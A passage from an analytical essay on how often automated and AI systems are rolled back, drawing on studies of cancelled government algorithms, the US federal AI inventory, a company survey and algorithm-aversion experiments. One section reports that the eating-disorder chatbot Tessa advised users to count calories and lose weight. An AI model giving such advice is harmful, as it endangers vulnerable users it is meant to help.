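| Procurement or ownership | 6 | 10% |
| Other | 5 | 8% |
| The supplier withdrew the system | 3 | 5% |

The counts total 147, about 2.4 factors per system. Illinois, for example, dropped its Rapid Safety Feedback program in 2017 after two years. The program had rated 369 children under nine as having a 100% chance of death or serious injury within two years, yet it failed to predict two deaths that caused public controversy. The *Chicago Tribune* reported on its failures, and an official investigation found that the child-welfare department had mishandled a contract awarded without competition. A new director then declined to renew the contract. Effectiveness, media coverage, official review and procurement all played some part in the decision.

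The table also mixes reasons for stopping a system with the ways people who can act learn of those reasons. Poor accuracy is a reason, but a minister often hears about it through a newspaper investigation. An agency may say it stopped a system because of errors when it only looked for them after a reporter called. The table therefore doesn't settle whether effectiveness mattered more than media coverage, even though effectiveness ranks higher.

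"Legal action" is similarly broad. Nine of the 19 cases were city council votes to ban a technology. The other ten were legal challenges. Eight had succeeded, one was pending, and one ended when the government gave up the system before a ruling. The list can't show how often legal challenges succeed, because a lawsuit that failed to stop a system would not have put that system on it.

Media coverage played a part in 17 of the 31 cancellations that came after implementation, but apparently not in the other 14. Some governments stop systems without a scandal. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tested PRECOBS, software that predicted where burglars would strike next. An operator checked each prediction before it went to the local police. The state asked an outside institute, part of the Max Planck Society, to evaluate the trial. The institute found the software moderately effective in cities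 and ineffective in rural areas, and judged that the money would be better spent elsewhere. The interior minister ended the project in 2019, with little public criticism before or after.

### From discovery to death in six phases

Johnson and colleagues focused more on what happens between the first complaint and the final decision. They built dated timelines for 40 campaigns against algorithms. Of the 40 campaigns, 24 ended in abandonment, and 16 of the 40 took place outside the United States. They found cases in the academic literature, three incident databases and conversations with experts, and stopped adding cases when new ones produced no new themes.

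"The Fall of an Algorithm" divides a typical campaign against an algorithm into six phases. In discovery, outsiders learn that the algorithm exists or that it does harm. In diagnosis, they gather evidence by testing its output or requesting records about its design. In dissemination, they spread the criticism through the press, social media or street protests. Dialogue begins when the owner responds, whether by admitting the problem or attacking the critics. In the decision phase, the owner, a court or a legislature chooses to repair the algorithm, abandon it or leave it alone. The last phase, death, covers the shutdown and any redress for people the algorithm harmed. Campaigns can skip phases or go back to earlier ones.

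The chatbot Tessa went from its first national controversy to shutdown in about a week. The US National Eating Disorders Association had launched it in February 2022 to teach people coping skills. In May 2023 the broadcaster NPR reported that the association had fired its helpline staff after they decided to unionize, and planned to send people to Tessa instead. Five days later an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa recommended counting calories and losing weight, advice that can trigger an eating disorder. An association vice-president accused the activist of lying, then retracted the accusation. Two days after the post, the association announced it would shut Tessa down.

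The screenshots were the obvious trigger, but Tessa had already been available for 15 months. If it had given similar advice before, that had not made the news. The dispute over the helpline probably mattered because it gave many more people a reason to test the bot.

Oregon took longer to stop using its child-welfare algorithm, and its reasons are harder to establish. From 2018, workers on the state's child-abuse hotline saw a risk score for each family as they decided whether to send an investigator. Ho and Burke (2022), in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, reported that the Department of Human Services told staff on 19 May 2022 that they would stop using the tool at the end of June. The Associated Press had recently reported on research into a similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that had inspired Oregon's. That tool had initially flagged a disproportionate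 number of Black children for mandatory neglect investigations.

Johnson and colleagues describe this as Oregon halting a four-year pilot two weeks after the AP story, but both the timing and the description of the tool as a pilot are doubtful. Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services Ends Its Use of Child Abuse Risk* (2022) dates the AP review to April, at least 19 days before the email. Oregon Department of Human Services' *Safety at Screening Research Brief* (2019) reported that about 90% of hotline screeners had completed their training and were using the tool, so it was much more than a small trial.

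The AP story may have caused the decision. Oregon senator Ron Wyden questioned the department about racial bias after reading it, and the department said that it wanted to reduce disparities. But the story was about another state's algorithm, and Oregon had built a correction for racial bias into its own. A spokesman told Ho and Burke that officials had long been considering a new screening process, though he wouldn't explain why they chose this one. The new process, called Structured Decision Making, was already common in other states and didn't use the algorithm. The story may well have sped up a change that was coming anyway.

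Oregon had also paused a second algorithm months earlier because its data were inadequate. That algorithm helped decide when foster children could go home. Ho and Burke mention the pause near the end of their article about the first tool, so a researcher who collects cases from headlines would find the racial-bias story but could easily miss the earlier pause.

### What speeds a campaign up or slows it down

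Johnson and colleagues identify seven factors that affected whether owners abandoned an algorithm and how long they took. Owners abandoned consumer products faster than governments abandoned software used on people who might not know it existed. Stand-alone products were easier to drop than algorithms that other procedures depended on. Owners also abandoned algorithms sooner when they had announced their plans early, when outsiders could test the algorithm, and when criticism was highly visible. A clearly stated purpose, such as cutting care costs, gave opponents something specific to argue against. New laws that banned a type of algorithm worked faster than lawsuits under existing laws.

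Tessa had most of the features that lead to a quick shutdown. Its users knew they were talking to a bot, anyone could test it, and its answers were easy to share. Families in Oregon had no such way to test the hotline's scores, and the state needed another way to screen calls before it could stop using the scores.

Owners themselves made most of the 24 decisions to abandon an algorithm. Decisions forced by courts or regulators took significantly longer and cost more. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose care budgets had fallen spent 2,000 hours on their case and more than $40,000 on experts.

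The study's main advantage over the government list is that it includes 16 campaigns that had not succeeded. One concerned Takaful, a Jordanian program that uses an algorithm to allocate cash to poor households. The campaign group Human Rights Watch started interviewing residents in 2021 and published a critical report in June 2023, which large media outlets covered. In the meantime, the Jordanian agency had repaired the algorithm so that it predicted who was eligible rather than how much they should get. Takaful was still running when Johnson and colleagues finished their study, so publicity evidently isn't enough by itself to end a program.

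Johnson and colleagues mostly describe the patterns in words and don't count how often each factor appeared among successes and failures. Because they chose well-documented cases, they also couldn't compare publicized campaigns with unpublicized ones. Some of their coding of cases is also unreliable. For example, they blame the algorithm in the SyRI ruling for thousands of false accusations of benefits fraud, apparently confusing SyRI with the separate Dutch childcare scandal.

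### An incident database and a survey of practitioners

Of the three counts, only Chappidi and Singh's has a known denominator. In October 2025 they searched the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced database of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. Of its 2,109 entries, 143 had a word such as "suspension", "termination" or "removal" in the field that describes the owner's response. They excluded 52 of these because the incident didn't involve an AI system or the owner hadn't really abandoned it. That left the 91 abandonments, or 4.3% of the entries.

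The method probably misses some abandonments. If a contributor wrote up an incident the week it happened and the owner withdrew the system a year later, the response field may never have been updated. Including all 143 matches would raise the share to 6.8%, although some of them clearly don't belong. Counting only the 77 systems that their owners abandoned after deployment would lower it to 3.7%.

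The two researchers recruited practitioners for their survey through LinkedIn, Slack, mailing lists and workshops. The 28 usable responses covered the 12 abandoned systems, the five that continued despite respondents' objections, and 23 that respondents considered justified. The paper's main comparison combines the 12 with the five, but readers can separate them using its case-by-case results. The paper's text and summary table give slightly different counts for the database cases.

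| Type of factor | Database, text (of 91) | Database, summary table (of 91) | Survey, abandoned (of 12) | Survey, continued despite objections (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 81 | 3 | 0 |
| Feedback or resistance from stakeholders | 48 | 45 | 6 | 2 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 38 | 37 | 1 | 0 |
| Problems in development, including poor performance | 26 | 23 | 11 | 3 |
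| Lack of money, skills, time or computing power | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Organizational dynamics, such as changed priorities | 3 | 10 | 8 | 1 |

The discrepancies don't change the top of the ranking, though the figure for organizational dynamics more than triples from one version to the other. The database and the survey differ far more. Ethical concerns contributed to 89% of the public cases in the database but to only a quarter of the 12 abandonments in the survey. Development problems contributed to 11 of those 12 abandonments but to little more than a quarter of the public cases.

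This is partly because the two sources cover different systems. Respondents said that only one of the 12 abandonments happened at deployment and two at model retraining, so as few as one may have been a rollback. A system that was never used on the public has had little chance to discriminate against anyone, but a shortage of usable data can end a project in its first month.

Observers also have different information. Journalists can document a biased result but rarely see the budget meeting, and engineers who know that the data were poor may never hear what the legal department said. Critics of Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, complained about misinformation, but a university spokesperson cited the cost of maintaining the model. If the researchers had relied on only one of those accounts, they would have counted Alpaca under a different cause.

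Even the public sources differ on the main reason for cancellation. Doubts about effectiveness lead the list that Redden and colleagues compiled, partly from government documents, while ethical concerns dominate a database of incidents and controversies. The sources agree more closely about outside pressure. Civil-society criticism influenced 43% of the government cancellations, and stakeholder feedback influenced about half of the database cases. But Johnson and colleagues searched the same database as Chappidi and Singh, and their study and Redden and colleagues' both include SyRI and PredPol. Because of this overlap, the studies' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate samples would be.

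The evidence supports only a rough ranking of the reasons systems are cancelled. When a system is already in use and its cancellation becomes public, the most commonly recorded factors are complaints about harm, outside pressure, and doubts about whether the system works. Inside organizations, and especially before launch, technical problems and shifting priorities seem to matter more.

### How a trigger can look decisive when it isn't

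A list of cancelled systems gives no rollback rate, and because it leaves out the systems that survived, it can make a common event look like a cause. In a hypothetical example, 200 systems fail, their owners roll back 40 of them, and the press covers 32 of those 40 failures, or 80%. A researcher who looked only at the rollbacks would probably call press coverage the leading trigger. But if the press covered the other 160 failures just as often, coverage would not be associated with rollback.

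| | Rolled back | Not rolled back | Share rolled back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press coverage | 32 | 128 | 32 of 160, or 20% |
| No press coverage | 8 | 32 | 8 of 40, or 20% |

Here coverage makes no difference. It preceded most rollbacks only because it followed most failures. If the press had instead covered just 48 of the 160 failures that led to no rollback, the rollback rate would be 40% with coverage (32 of 80) and about 7% without (8 of 120). Coverage would then strongly predict rollback. The study of rollbacks alone would yield the same 80% in both situations.

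A lack of resources contributed to half of the 12 abandonments in the survey. Respondents also reported it in three of the five systems that continued despite their objections. Five systems are too few to show that resources don't matter, but they are a reason to distrust a ranking of triggers based only on the 12 abandonments.

Even a strong difference between the two groups would not prove that press coverage causes rollbacks. Reporters tend to choose the systems with the worst failures, which owners might have cancelled anyway. Researchers also judge which factors contributed to each outcome by reading about the case, often in the press, which has an interest in presenting its own investigation as the turning point.

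### Systems that return under another name, place or vendor

Abandoned systems also come back, which complicates any count. Chappidi and Singh found this often enough to call it a likely outcome. Malta stopped a video-surveillance program called Safe City, then reopened it years later with a new board to oversee it. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis from its algorithm and went on screening applicants, which is closer to repairing a system than reviving one. Neither case remained in the count of 91.

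Ideas and staff also move between countries. In the early 2010s, New Zealand tested a model that predicted which young children were at risk of abuse. A minister shelved it in 2015 after academics objected that it would mostly single out poor families. According to Redden and colleagues, some of its developers later built tools elsewhere, including the one in Allegheny County. Oregon then modelled a tool on Allegheny's and dropped it in 2022. Counting cancellations by country would record the New Zealand and Oregon cases separately, without showing the connection between them.

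Of the cancelled systems, PredPol has the best-documented aftermath. The software used ten years of records on the type, place and time of crimes to predict which 500-by-500-foot squares would have crime in the next 12 hours. Los Angeles police used it for thefts of and from vehicles, and gave officers the predicted squares at the start of each shift. Officers decided what to do there, so PredPol influenced only where they patrolled.

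The Los Angeles police announced in April 2020 that they would stop using PredPol, and their chief blamed budget pressure from COVID-19. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which had campaigned against the city's predictive policing since 2010, credited its own organizing. The department's inspector general had also found in 2019 that officers used such programs too inconsistently for anyone to judge their effect. These explanations are compatible, because a police department that has to save money will probably look first at software that protesters keep opposing at its weekly oversight meetings.

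The department had been less open about LASER, a related program that gave people points for things like gang membership and past arrests. It reportedly suspended LASER in August 2018, but the public didn't find out until the following spring. A researcher who checked that winter would have counted LASER as still running.

PredPol's maker later renamed itself Geolitica and, according to Johnson and colleagues, replaced the slogan "The Predictive Policing Company" with "Data-Driven Community Policing". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that wants cities to ban predictive policing, estimated that around 38 cities were using PredPol in 2021. Johnson and colleagues still count PredPol as one abandoned system because they count a product as abandoned if at least one user drops it. Counting each city separately would show a few departures among dozens of customers.

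In 2023 much of the business passed to SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot-detection system ShotSpotter and had bought a rival predictive-policing product, HunchLab, in 2018. Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Looking To Compound Bad Cop Tech Ideas By Acquiring Predictive Policing* (2023) relays a *Wired* report that SoundThinking was acquiring Geolitica's patents and customers. SoundThinking's chief executive told investors that it had already hired the engineers and would move the customers to its own patrol-management product. A police department that accepted the move would have changed vendors without taking any decisions back from software.

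SoundThinking's *Form 10-K* for 2023 describes ResourceRouter, formerly ShotSpotter Connect, which directs patrols. Johnson and colleagues say that SoundThinking still maintains versions of Geolitica's algorithms, but it is unclear how much of PredPol's method survives in ResourceRouter. SoundThinking (2025) announced that ResourceRouter's customer base had more than doubled in 2024, but didn't give the number of customers. The company credited new features that put building gate codes, warrants and other information on officers' phones, so the growth doesn't measure how many departments wanted software to choose where they patrol.

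## Counts from government inventories and company surveys

Unlike lists of cancelled systems, government inventories and company surveys have a known total, but their figures differ widely. US federal agencies marked about 9% of the AI uses they reported for 2025 as retired. In a 2026 survey of large companies, 74% of those with a live customer-facing AI agent had withdrawn one. Neither figure measures the share of automated systems that lose authority after a failure.

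### What "retired" means in the US federal inventory

Most US federal agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI uses, and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines the lists. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported about 3,600 uses, roughly 9% of them retired. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent rebuild of OMB's data, gives the exact counts.

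| Stage | Uses | Share of 3,611 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 1,479 | 41% |
| Deployed | 1,040 | 29% |
| Pilot | 440 | 12% |
| Retired | 314 | 9% |
| No stage given | 338 | 9% |

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a retired use as one that was on the agency's list the year before and whose "development and/or use has since been discontinued". The label therefore covers both a chatbot abandoned at the design stage and a fraud detector switched off because it accused innocent people. OMB's form has 32 possible fields, including ones for vendors, training data and appeals, but none for why a use ended.

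The "retired" label also misses cases where an agency narrows a system's authority or restores human approval, because the system is still "deployed" and the form has no field for the change. It can miss some shutdowns too. A tool that an agency launches in February and drops in November may never have been on the previous year's list, which the definition of "retired" requires.

Even as a count of discontinued projects, 9% is too low. Every retired use should come from the 2024 list, which had 2,133 entries according to FedScoop, and 314 is about 15% of that. The 2025 list is longer partly because agencies reported more fully. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mainly by adding research projects that it hadn't listed before. None of those additions could count as retired in 2025, so they lowered the percentage without any agency becoming more loyal to its software. (The 2024 total itself varies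 by source. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* uses 1,757, which looks like an earlier, incomplete count.)

To calculate a rollback rate, we'd need to know how many of the 314 retired systems had ever been in operation, which the inventory doesn't show. If all of them had, agencies would have retired 23% of the systems they ever deployed (314 of 1,354), but if only 31 had, the share would be about 3%.

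It also contains little information about authority. The nearest thing to a measure is OMB's "high-impact" label, for AI that is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies applied the label to 445 uses, or 12%. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies AI at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that this test is "extremely narrow". An agency can argue that its software only informs an official, even if the official nearly always follows it.

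### Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounts for nearly a quarter of the retirements. Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) counted 72 retired uses, almost a third of the 227 on the department's 2024 list. Military Times reports that the VA's inventory gives no reasons for deactivating individual systems. A spokesperson said the department discontinues any high-impact use that it can't bring into compliance with the rules, but the statement doesn't identify which of the 72, if any, were retired for that reason.

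At least one of the retired tools probably never had any authority to lose. The VA had planned a tool called MARS to sort technical incident reports by whether patients might be at risk. It was at the "initiated" stage in 2024, and a year later the VA listed it as retired. The department's active uses rose slightly, from 130 to 138. MeriTalk reports another 136 in pre-deployment, and some of those will presumably be retired without ever running.

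Max Claps, an analyst at the research firm IDC, argued in Federal News Network's *AI and Data Exchange 2025* that many retirements can be a good sign. He said an agency that drops 20% to 30% of its AI uses may have a working process for weeding out ideas that don't prove their value, while an agency with no retirements may have stopped experimenting. That seems right for projects like MARS, but it is less reassuring when an agency retires a system it has used on people for years.

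FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found four newly retired uses in the Department of Homeland Security's July 2026 update. The oldest was the "Hurricane Score", which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used since February 2019. It rated how likely people were to abscond while living in the community during their immigration cases, on a scale from one to five, with five the most likely. ICE also retired a tool for screening job applicants' résumés about six months after launching it. The Coast Guard retired a system for spotting people in the water, which had been operational since September 2024. The fourth, a programming tool, was the only one still in pre-deployment.

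Three of these four retirements therefore ended real use, whereas MARS had barely started, though all four carry the same label. Wirtschafter could only guess that the Hurricane Score was retired because it hadn't helped ICE in the way the agency intended.

A count of retirements would not include two other changes in the same update. The department deleted its entry for AskTSA, which had helped staff categorize travellers' questions since December 2024, and gave no justification. ICE moved a licence-plate reader from "deployed" back to "pilot", also without justification, and removed its description of the tool's safeguards. If ICE really cut the reader back to a small trial, the change narrowed the tool's use. But OMB exempts limited pilots from the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, so ICE also had a reason to change only the label.

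Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that some agencies don't give their AI uses permanent identifiers, so researchers have to match entries by agency and name. They matched just over 1,000 uses between 2024 and 2025. Rollbacks are hard to track this way because an entry that disappears might reflect a shutdown or the same software under a new name.

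### A deadline instead of a failure

The federal lists show a trigger in one instance. A 2025 OMB memo gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put in place safeguards for high-impact AI, such as testing, monitoring and a way to appeal. It told them to stop using such a system if they couldn't properly reduce its risks, even if it hadn't harmed anyone.

According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the VA moved four high-impact uses from deployed to pre-deployment or retired, and reported on safeguards for the 90 that remained. Four out of 94 is about 4%, which is probably the closest figure in the federal record to a rollback rate for high-impact systems. The figure covers only one department and a few months around a deadline, and FedScoop's account doesn't establish that staff had stopped using all four.

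The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short, but did not give a number. The State Department said it had decommissioned nothing, though its updated list showed a high-impact pilot as retired.

Other agencies reclassified their tools. The Department of Energy decided that two Microsoft Copilot tools at one of its laboratories were not high-impact after all, which removed the duty to add safeguards. The decision may well have been right, since Copilot is mostly an office assistant. But reclassification also gives an agency facing this kind of deadline an alternative to repairing a tool or rolling it back, and it takes far less work than either.

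### The Dutch and UK registers

The Netherlands has a public register of government algorithms, and the UK publishes algorithmic transparency records. In both, agencies can mark a system as no longer in use, but counting these entries would not give the number of rollbacks, for the same reasons as in the United States.

The registers also started late. The Dutch one opened in December 2022, almost three years after a court stopped SyRI, so it did not exist when the country's best-known shutdown happened. Agencies have added their systems gradually since then, and they have little reason to register systems they have already abandoned. The share of entries marked "out of use" in either register would mostly reflect how diligently agencies fill in the forms.

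### A survey in which 74% had withdrawn an agent

Companies have no comparable inventory, so the evidence comes from surveys. The most direct is by Sinch, a Swedish company that sells messaging and calling infrastructure to businesses. *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026) reports that Sinch surveyed 2,527 decision-makers in ten countries and six industries in January 2026. All were responsible for AI in customer communications at organizations with at least 1,000 employees. An outside panel company recruited them.

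Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) reports how companies that had deployed an AI agent answered when asked whether one had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure". The last column below recalculates the answers as shares of the companies that answered yes.

| Answer | Share of companies with deployed agents | Share of those with a rollback |
|---|---|---|
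| Yes, because personal data leaked | 30.7% | 41% |
| Yes, because of hallucination or risk to the brand | 20.8% | 28% |
| Yes, because the agent's actions couldn't be audited | 16.8% | 23% |
| Yes, for another governance reason | 5.9% | 8% |
| No | 22.8% | |
| Don't know | 3.0% | |

The four "yes" answers in this chart add up to 74.2%, the overall rollback rate, so each must be a share of all companies with deployed agents. Sinch's text wrongly describes the 31% for data leaks as a share of the companies that reported a rollback, and Customer Experience Dive passed on similar figures as the causes of rollbacks. Data leaks actually account for about two-fifths of the reported rollbacks, though the ranking of causes stays the same.

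The decimals aren't very reliable either. The rounded answers (31, 21, 17, 6, 23 and 3) add up to 101, and dividing each by 101 gives the published percentages exactly, so somebody probably rescaled the rounded numbers to make the chart total 100.

Sinch (2026) reported in a press release that 74% "of enterprises" have rolled back an agent. Only 62% of the companies surveyed had an agent in production, so the share of all surveyed companies is closer to 46%. Sinch also screened out companies with no plans to use AI for this purpose, so the share among large companies in general would be lower still.

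The question also leaves unclear what counts as a yes. Software engineers say they have "rolled back" a program when they restore an earlier version after a bad update, so a respondent could honestly have counted an agent that was only repaired and was back at work an hour later with the same powers. The question is also too narrow, because it covers only governance failures. Klarna, which brought people back partly because some customers preferred them, could honestly have answered no. Each company appears under a single cause, although Redden and colleagues found more than two factors per cancellation in their government cases.

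The answers vary a good deal by region.

| Region | Respondents | Companies with agents that had withdrawn one |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 824 | 63% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 581 | 70% |
| Latin America | 536 | 82% |
| Asia-Pacific | 586 | 83% |

The 20-point gap between North America and Asia-Pacific is too large to be chance in samples of this size. The national figures are less certain. France has the highest rate, 90%, which Sinch attributes to the country's strict data regulator. But only about 185 respondents were from France, and perhaps 115 of them had a live agent, so the margin of error is five or six points either way, and Mexico's true rate may not be lower, though it measured 85%. By industry, the rate ranges from 66% in technology to 85% in professional services.

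The reported rate also depends on whom Sinch asked. Among technical leaders, 78% reported a rollback, according to Sinch's *The visibility gap that’s dividing leaders*, compared with 69% of business leaders in *The AI Production Paradox*. The two groups come from similar companies, so some of the business leaders probably never heard about an agent that their engineers had withdrawn. If so, the true rate is above 74%. The technical leaders may also have been counting those one-hour repairs.

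Sinch has a commercial interest in finding that most agents run into trouble, because it sells communications infrastructure. In its press release, Sinch says that satisfaction with this infrastructure is the strongest predictor of successful deployment, and that 86% of companies have considered or are considering new providers. The numbers are still usable, since Sinch published the wording and the full set of answers, but its commercial interest is a reason to prefer the chart to the headline.

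### Why companies with mature safeguards reported more rollbacks

Among companies that called their safeguards fully mature, the rollback rate was 81%. One might have expected it to be lower.

Sinch's explanation is that companies with better monitoring notice failures that others miss. Its product chief, Daniel Morris, said in the press release that the most advanced organizations "aren't failing less; they're seeing failures sooner". He also argued there that if governance were the solution, the most mature teams would roll back less. These remarks are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that a high rollback rate is evidence that the safeguards work, while the second implies it is evidence that they don't and that companies need something else, such as better infrastructure.

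Greg Carlucci, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Customer Experience Dive that he saw the high rate as almost a positive, because companies can't find every problem until customers use the tool. His reasoning fits the monitoring explanation, but it would also apply to companies with weak safeguards.

The link between mature safeguards and rollbacks could have at least two other explanations. A company may have withdrawn an agent that leaked customer data, then built its safeguards in response. Or companies with mature safeguards may run more agents and have run them for longer, which gives them more chances to have ever withdrawn one. Sinch's data on financial companies give the second explanation some support, since those with more mature safeguards were also further along in deployment. However, financial companies as a group had a below-average rollback rate of 69%, which counts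 against it.

Sinch could separate these explanations by asking when each company introduced its safeguards, when it withdrew the agent, and how many agents it had, instead of relying on a single yes-or-no answer. Respondents also described their own maturity, and 90% said they were ready to let agents communicate with customers autonomously at scale. These confident respondents had a rollback rate of 75%, practically the same as everyone else's.

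### Scrapped projects and agents that act alone

News stories about companies giving up on AI often rely on a survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence of more than 1,000 companies in North America and Europe. S&P reported in 2025 that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% the year before. The average company scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept before they reached production.

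That last figure contains no rollbacks, since none of those projects was ever in use. The 42% may contain some, but an "initiative" can be anything from a slide deck to a working product. A company could abandon nine ideas out of ten without ever taking a decision back from an automated system, while another could launch everything it tries and spend the following year withdrawing it. The first company would report many abandoned projects in S&P Global's survey and no rollbacks in Sinch's.

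Neither survey establishes how much authority the AI had. An agent that answers customers by itself and one that drafts replies for staff to send could both count as a live agent in customer communications. A mid-2025 Gartner survey of 360 managers in charge of business software addressed this more directly. About three-quarters of their organizations were piloting or had deployed some kind of AI agent, but only 15% of the managers were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous ones, which work without human oversight. The share that had actually deployed one must have been smaller.

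That was well over a year ago, and agents have improved a lot since. Managers may also underestimate how much autonomy their staff give agents. In Anthropic's usage data, for example, experienced users of its coding agent switched off all approvals in over 40% of sessions. If an engineer does that at a company whose policy requires human oversight, the manager will report in a survey that the company has no autonomous agents. The company also won't report a rollback when the engineer turns approvals back on.

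### How a low rate per system becomes a high rate per company

Sinch's 74% is far higher than rates such as the 4.3% of entries in an incident database that ended in abandonment. Much of the gap could come from counting companies instead of systems.

If a company runs *n* systems that fail independently, and each has a probability *p* of a rollback, its chance of at least one rollback is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 13 systems and a 10% chance per system, the chance of no rollbacks is 0.9¹³, or about 25%, so the chance of at least one is about 75%. Many other combinations of *p* and *n* give nearly the same result.

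| Chance of rollback for each system | Systems the company runs | Chance of at least one rollback |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | 1 | 74% |
| 30% | 4 | 76% |
| 10% | 13 | 75% |
| 5% | 27 | 75% |
| 2% | 69 | 75% |

The figures of 13 agents per company and one failure in every ten agents are illustrative, and Sinch's published answers don't establish either. Without a count of the agents, the 74% is compatible with almost any rate per system.

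The same arithmetic could explain the 81% for companies with mature safeguards. If each system has a 10% chance of a rollback, a company with 16 agents has an 81% chance of at least one. Having three more agents than in the earlier example would account for the whole difference between these companies and the average, even if monitoring and quality were the same.

The weakest assumption is that rollbacks are independent. A company's agents often share a model, a customer database and a security team, so one leak may lead it to withdraw several at once. If all 13 agents were always withdrawn together, the company's chance of a rollback would be the same 10% as for a single agent. Real companies are presumably somewhere between this case and full independence. The more their agents fail together, the higher the rollback rate per agent has to be to produce a figure like Sinch's.

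## Experiments on how people react when an algorithm errs

A company that withdraws an AI agent after a data leak may be overreacting, but a survey can't show this because nobody knows what the company would have done without the leak, or how many mistakes its staff make when they do the work themselves. Experiments can measure both on a small scale.

In the usual design, participants forecast something that has a known answer, and a statistical model forecasts the same thing. The researchers randomly assign participants to see how well the model does, how well they themselves do, both, or neither. Every participant then chooses whether their pay will depend on their own forecasts or the model's. Because the assignment is random, a large difference in choices between the groups almost certainly comes from what they saw.

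### Dropping a model that was more accurate

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies with 2,367 people. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers for a business school. They read details about real past students, such as test scores and work experience, and estimated each student's performance as a percentile of the class. Three of the four groups first did 15 practice cases with feedback. Everyone then chose whether to use their own forecasts or a model's for ten new students, and earned $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual result.

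*An example data analysis*, a tutorial that reworks the original data, gives the exact choices.

| What participants had seen | Chose the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 59 of 91 | 65% |
| Only their own results | 57 of 90 | 63% |
| Only the model's results | 23 of 90 | 26% |
| Both | 21 of 90 | 23% |

Seeing the model's results reduced the share of participants who chose it by about 40 percentage points. Seeing their own results made almost no difference to their choices, although their own errors were larger. In the group that saw both, the model was off by 23 percentiles on average and the participants by 27. Across all five studies, 83% of participants who saw both sets of results saw the model outperform them.

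Dietvorst and colleagues use the term algorithm aversion for choosing a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. In the admissions study, this mistake cost participants little, because the model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average and their own would have earned $1.38. Those figures imply that the model came within five percentiles of the actual result only about 18% of the time. Losing faith in a model that misses so often is fairly reasonable, but it is harder to defend participants' switching to their own forecasts, which missed even more often.

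High expectations are part of the explanation. In another task, participants ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Participants who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. They expected to get about 17 right themselves and got two. Experience roughly halved both expectations, but only confidence in the model fell consistently. Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, so they may have treated their own errors as temporary.

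The effect was much weaker in the airline task, where participants' errors were nearly twice the model's and fewer people turned against it. The correlation between seeing both sets of results and rejecting the model, calculated from the published test statistics, was 0.38 in the admissions study, 0.12 in the first airline study and 0.15 in a repeat with 1,036 people. In the first airline study, the effect was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model do better. People therefore seem less likely to reject an algorithm when its advantage is bigger, although the airline participants were also older and took part online.

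People who had seen the model err were less likely to choose it even when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so pride in their own forecasts doesn't fully explain the results.

### How a small power to adjust brings people back

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) told participants that a model for predicting school students' maths results was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In a laboratory study of 288 people, three of the four groups chose between using the model's forecasts and their own. Of those who had to accept every forecast unchanged, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among people who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among people who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

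An online study of 816 people varied how much they could adjust a model's forecasts. The model was chosen by 47% of those who could not adjust it, and by 71%, 71% and 68% of those who could adjust it by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles. A change of two percentiles barely reduces a typical error of 17.5, so people seem to want some say in the result more than they want a way to prevent mistakes. They also want a say when the adviser is human. In a further experiment, the option to adjust raised the share choosing another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share choosing an algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

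Those participants knew the model was imperfect but hadn't yet worked with it. In a third study, 818 people made ten forecasts, learned how large the errors were and chose again whether to use the model. More than 80% in every group kept using it in some form. Of those who had been able to adjust its forecasts in the first round, 30% now chose to use the model without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept its forecasts.

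Letting people adjust a result within fixed limits resembles narrowing, because the algorithm still sets most of the answer. Letting them adjust it freely is closer to restored approval, since no forecast counts until a person enters the final figure. An organization whose staff want a system shut down might therefore satisfy them with a much smaller change. However, a decision about whether to stop someone's benefits has no obvious equivalent of a two-percentile adjustment.

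Satisfying staff also doesn't guarantee fewer errors. In the second round of the third study, people who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were off by an average of 17.9 percentiles, about the same as those who used the model alone (18.2). Those who could adjust freely were off by 20.3, and those who relied on their own judgment by 24.5. Participants chose their own method, so the comparison is imperfect, but unlimited discretion probably made the model's forecasts worse. Many fraud findings at Michigan's unemployment agency were also wrong even when staff had some part in them.

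### People who haven't seen an error often prefer the algorithm

The first group in the admissions study had not seen the model perform. Almost two-thirds of them chose it, so they had no general dislike of algorithms.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured the same starting preference more finely. Participants made an estimate, received advice and could revise their answer. The researchers calculated the weight each person put on the advice:

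weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

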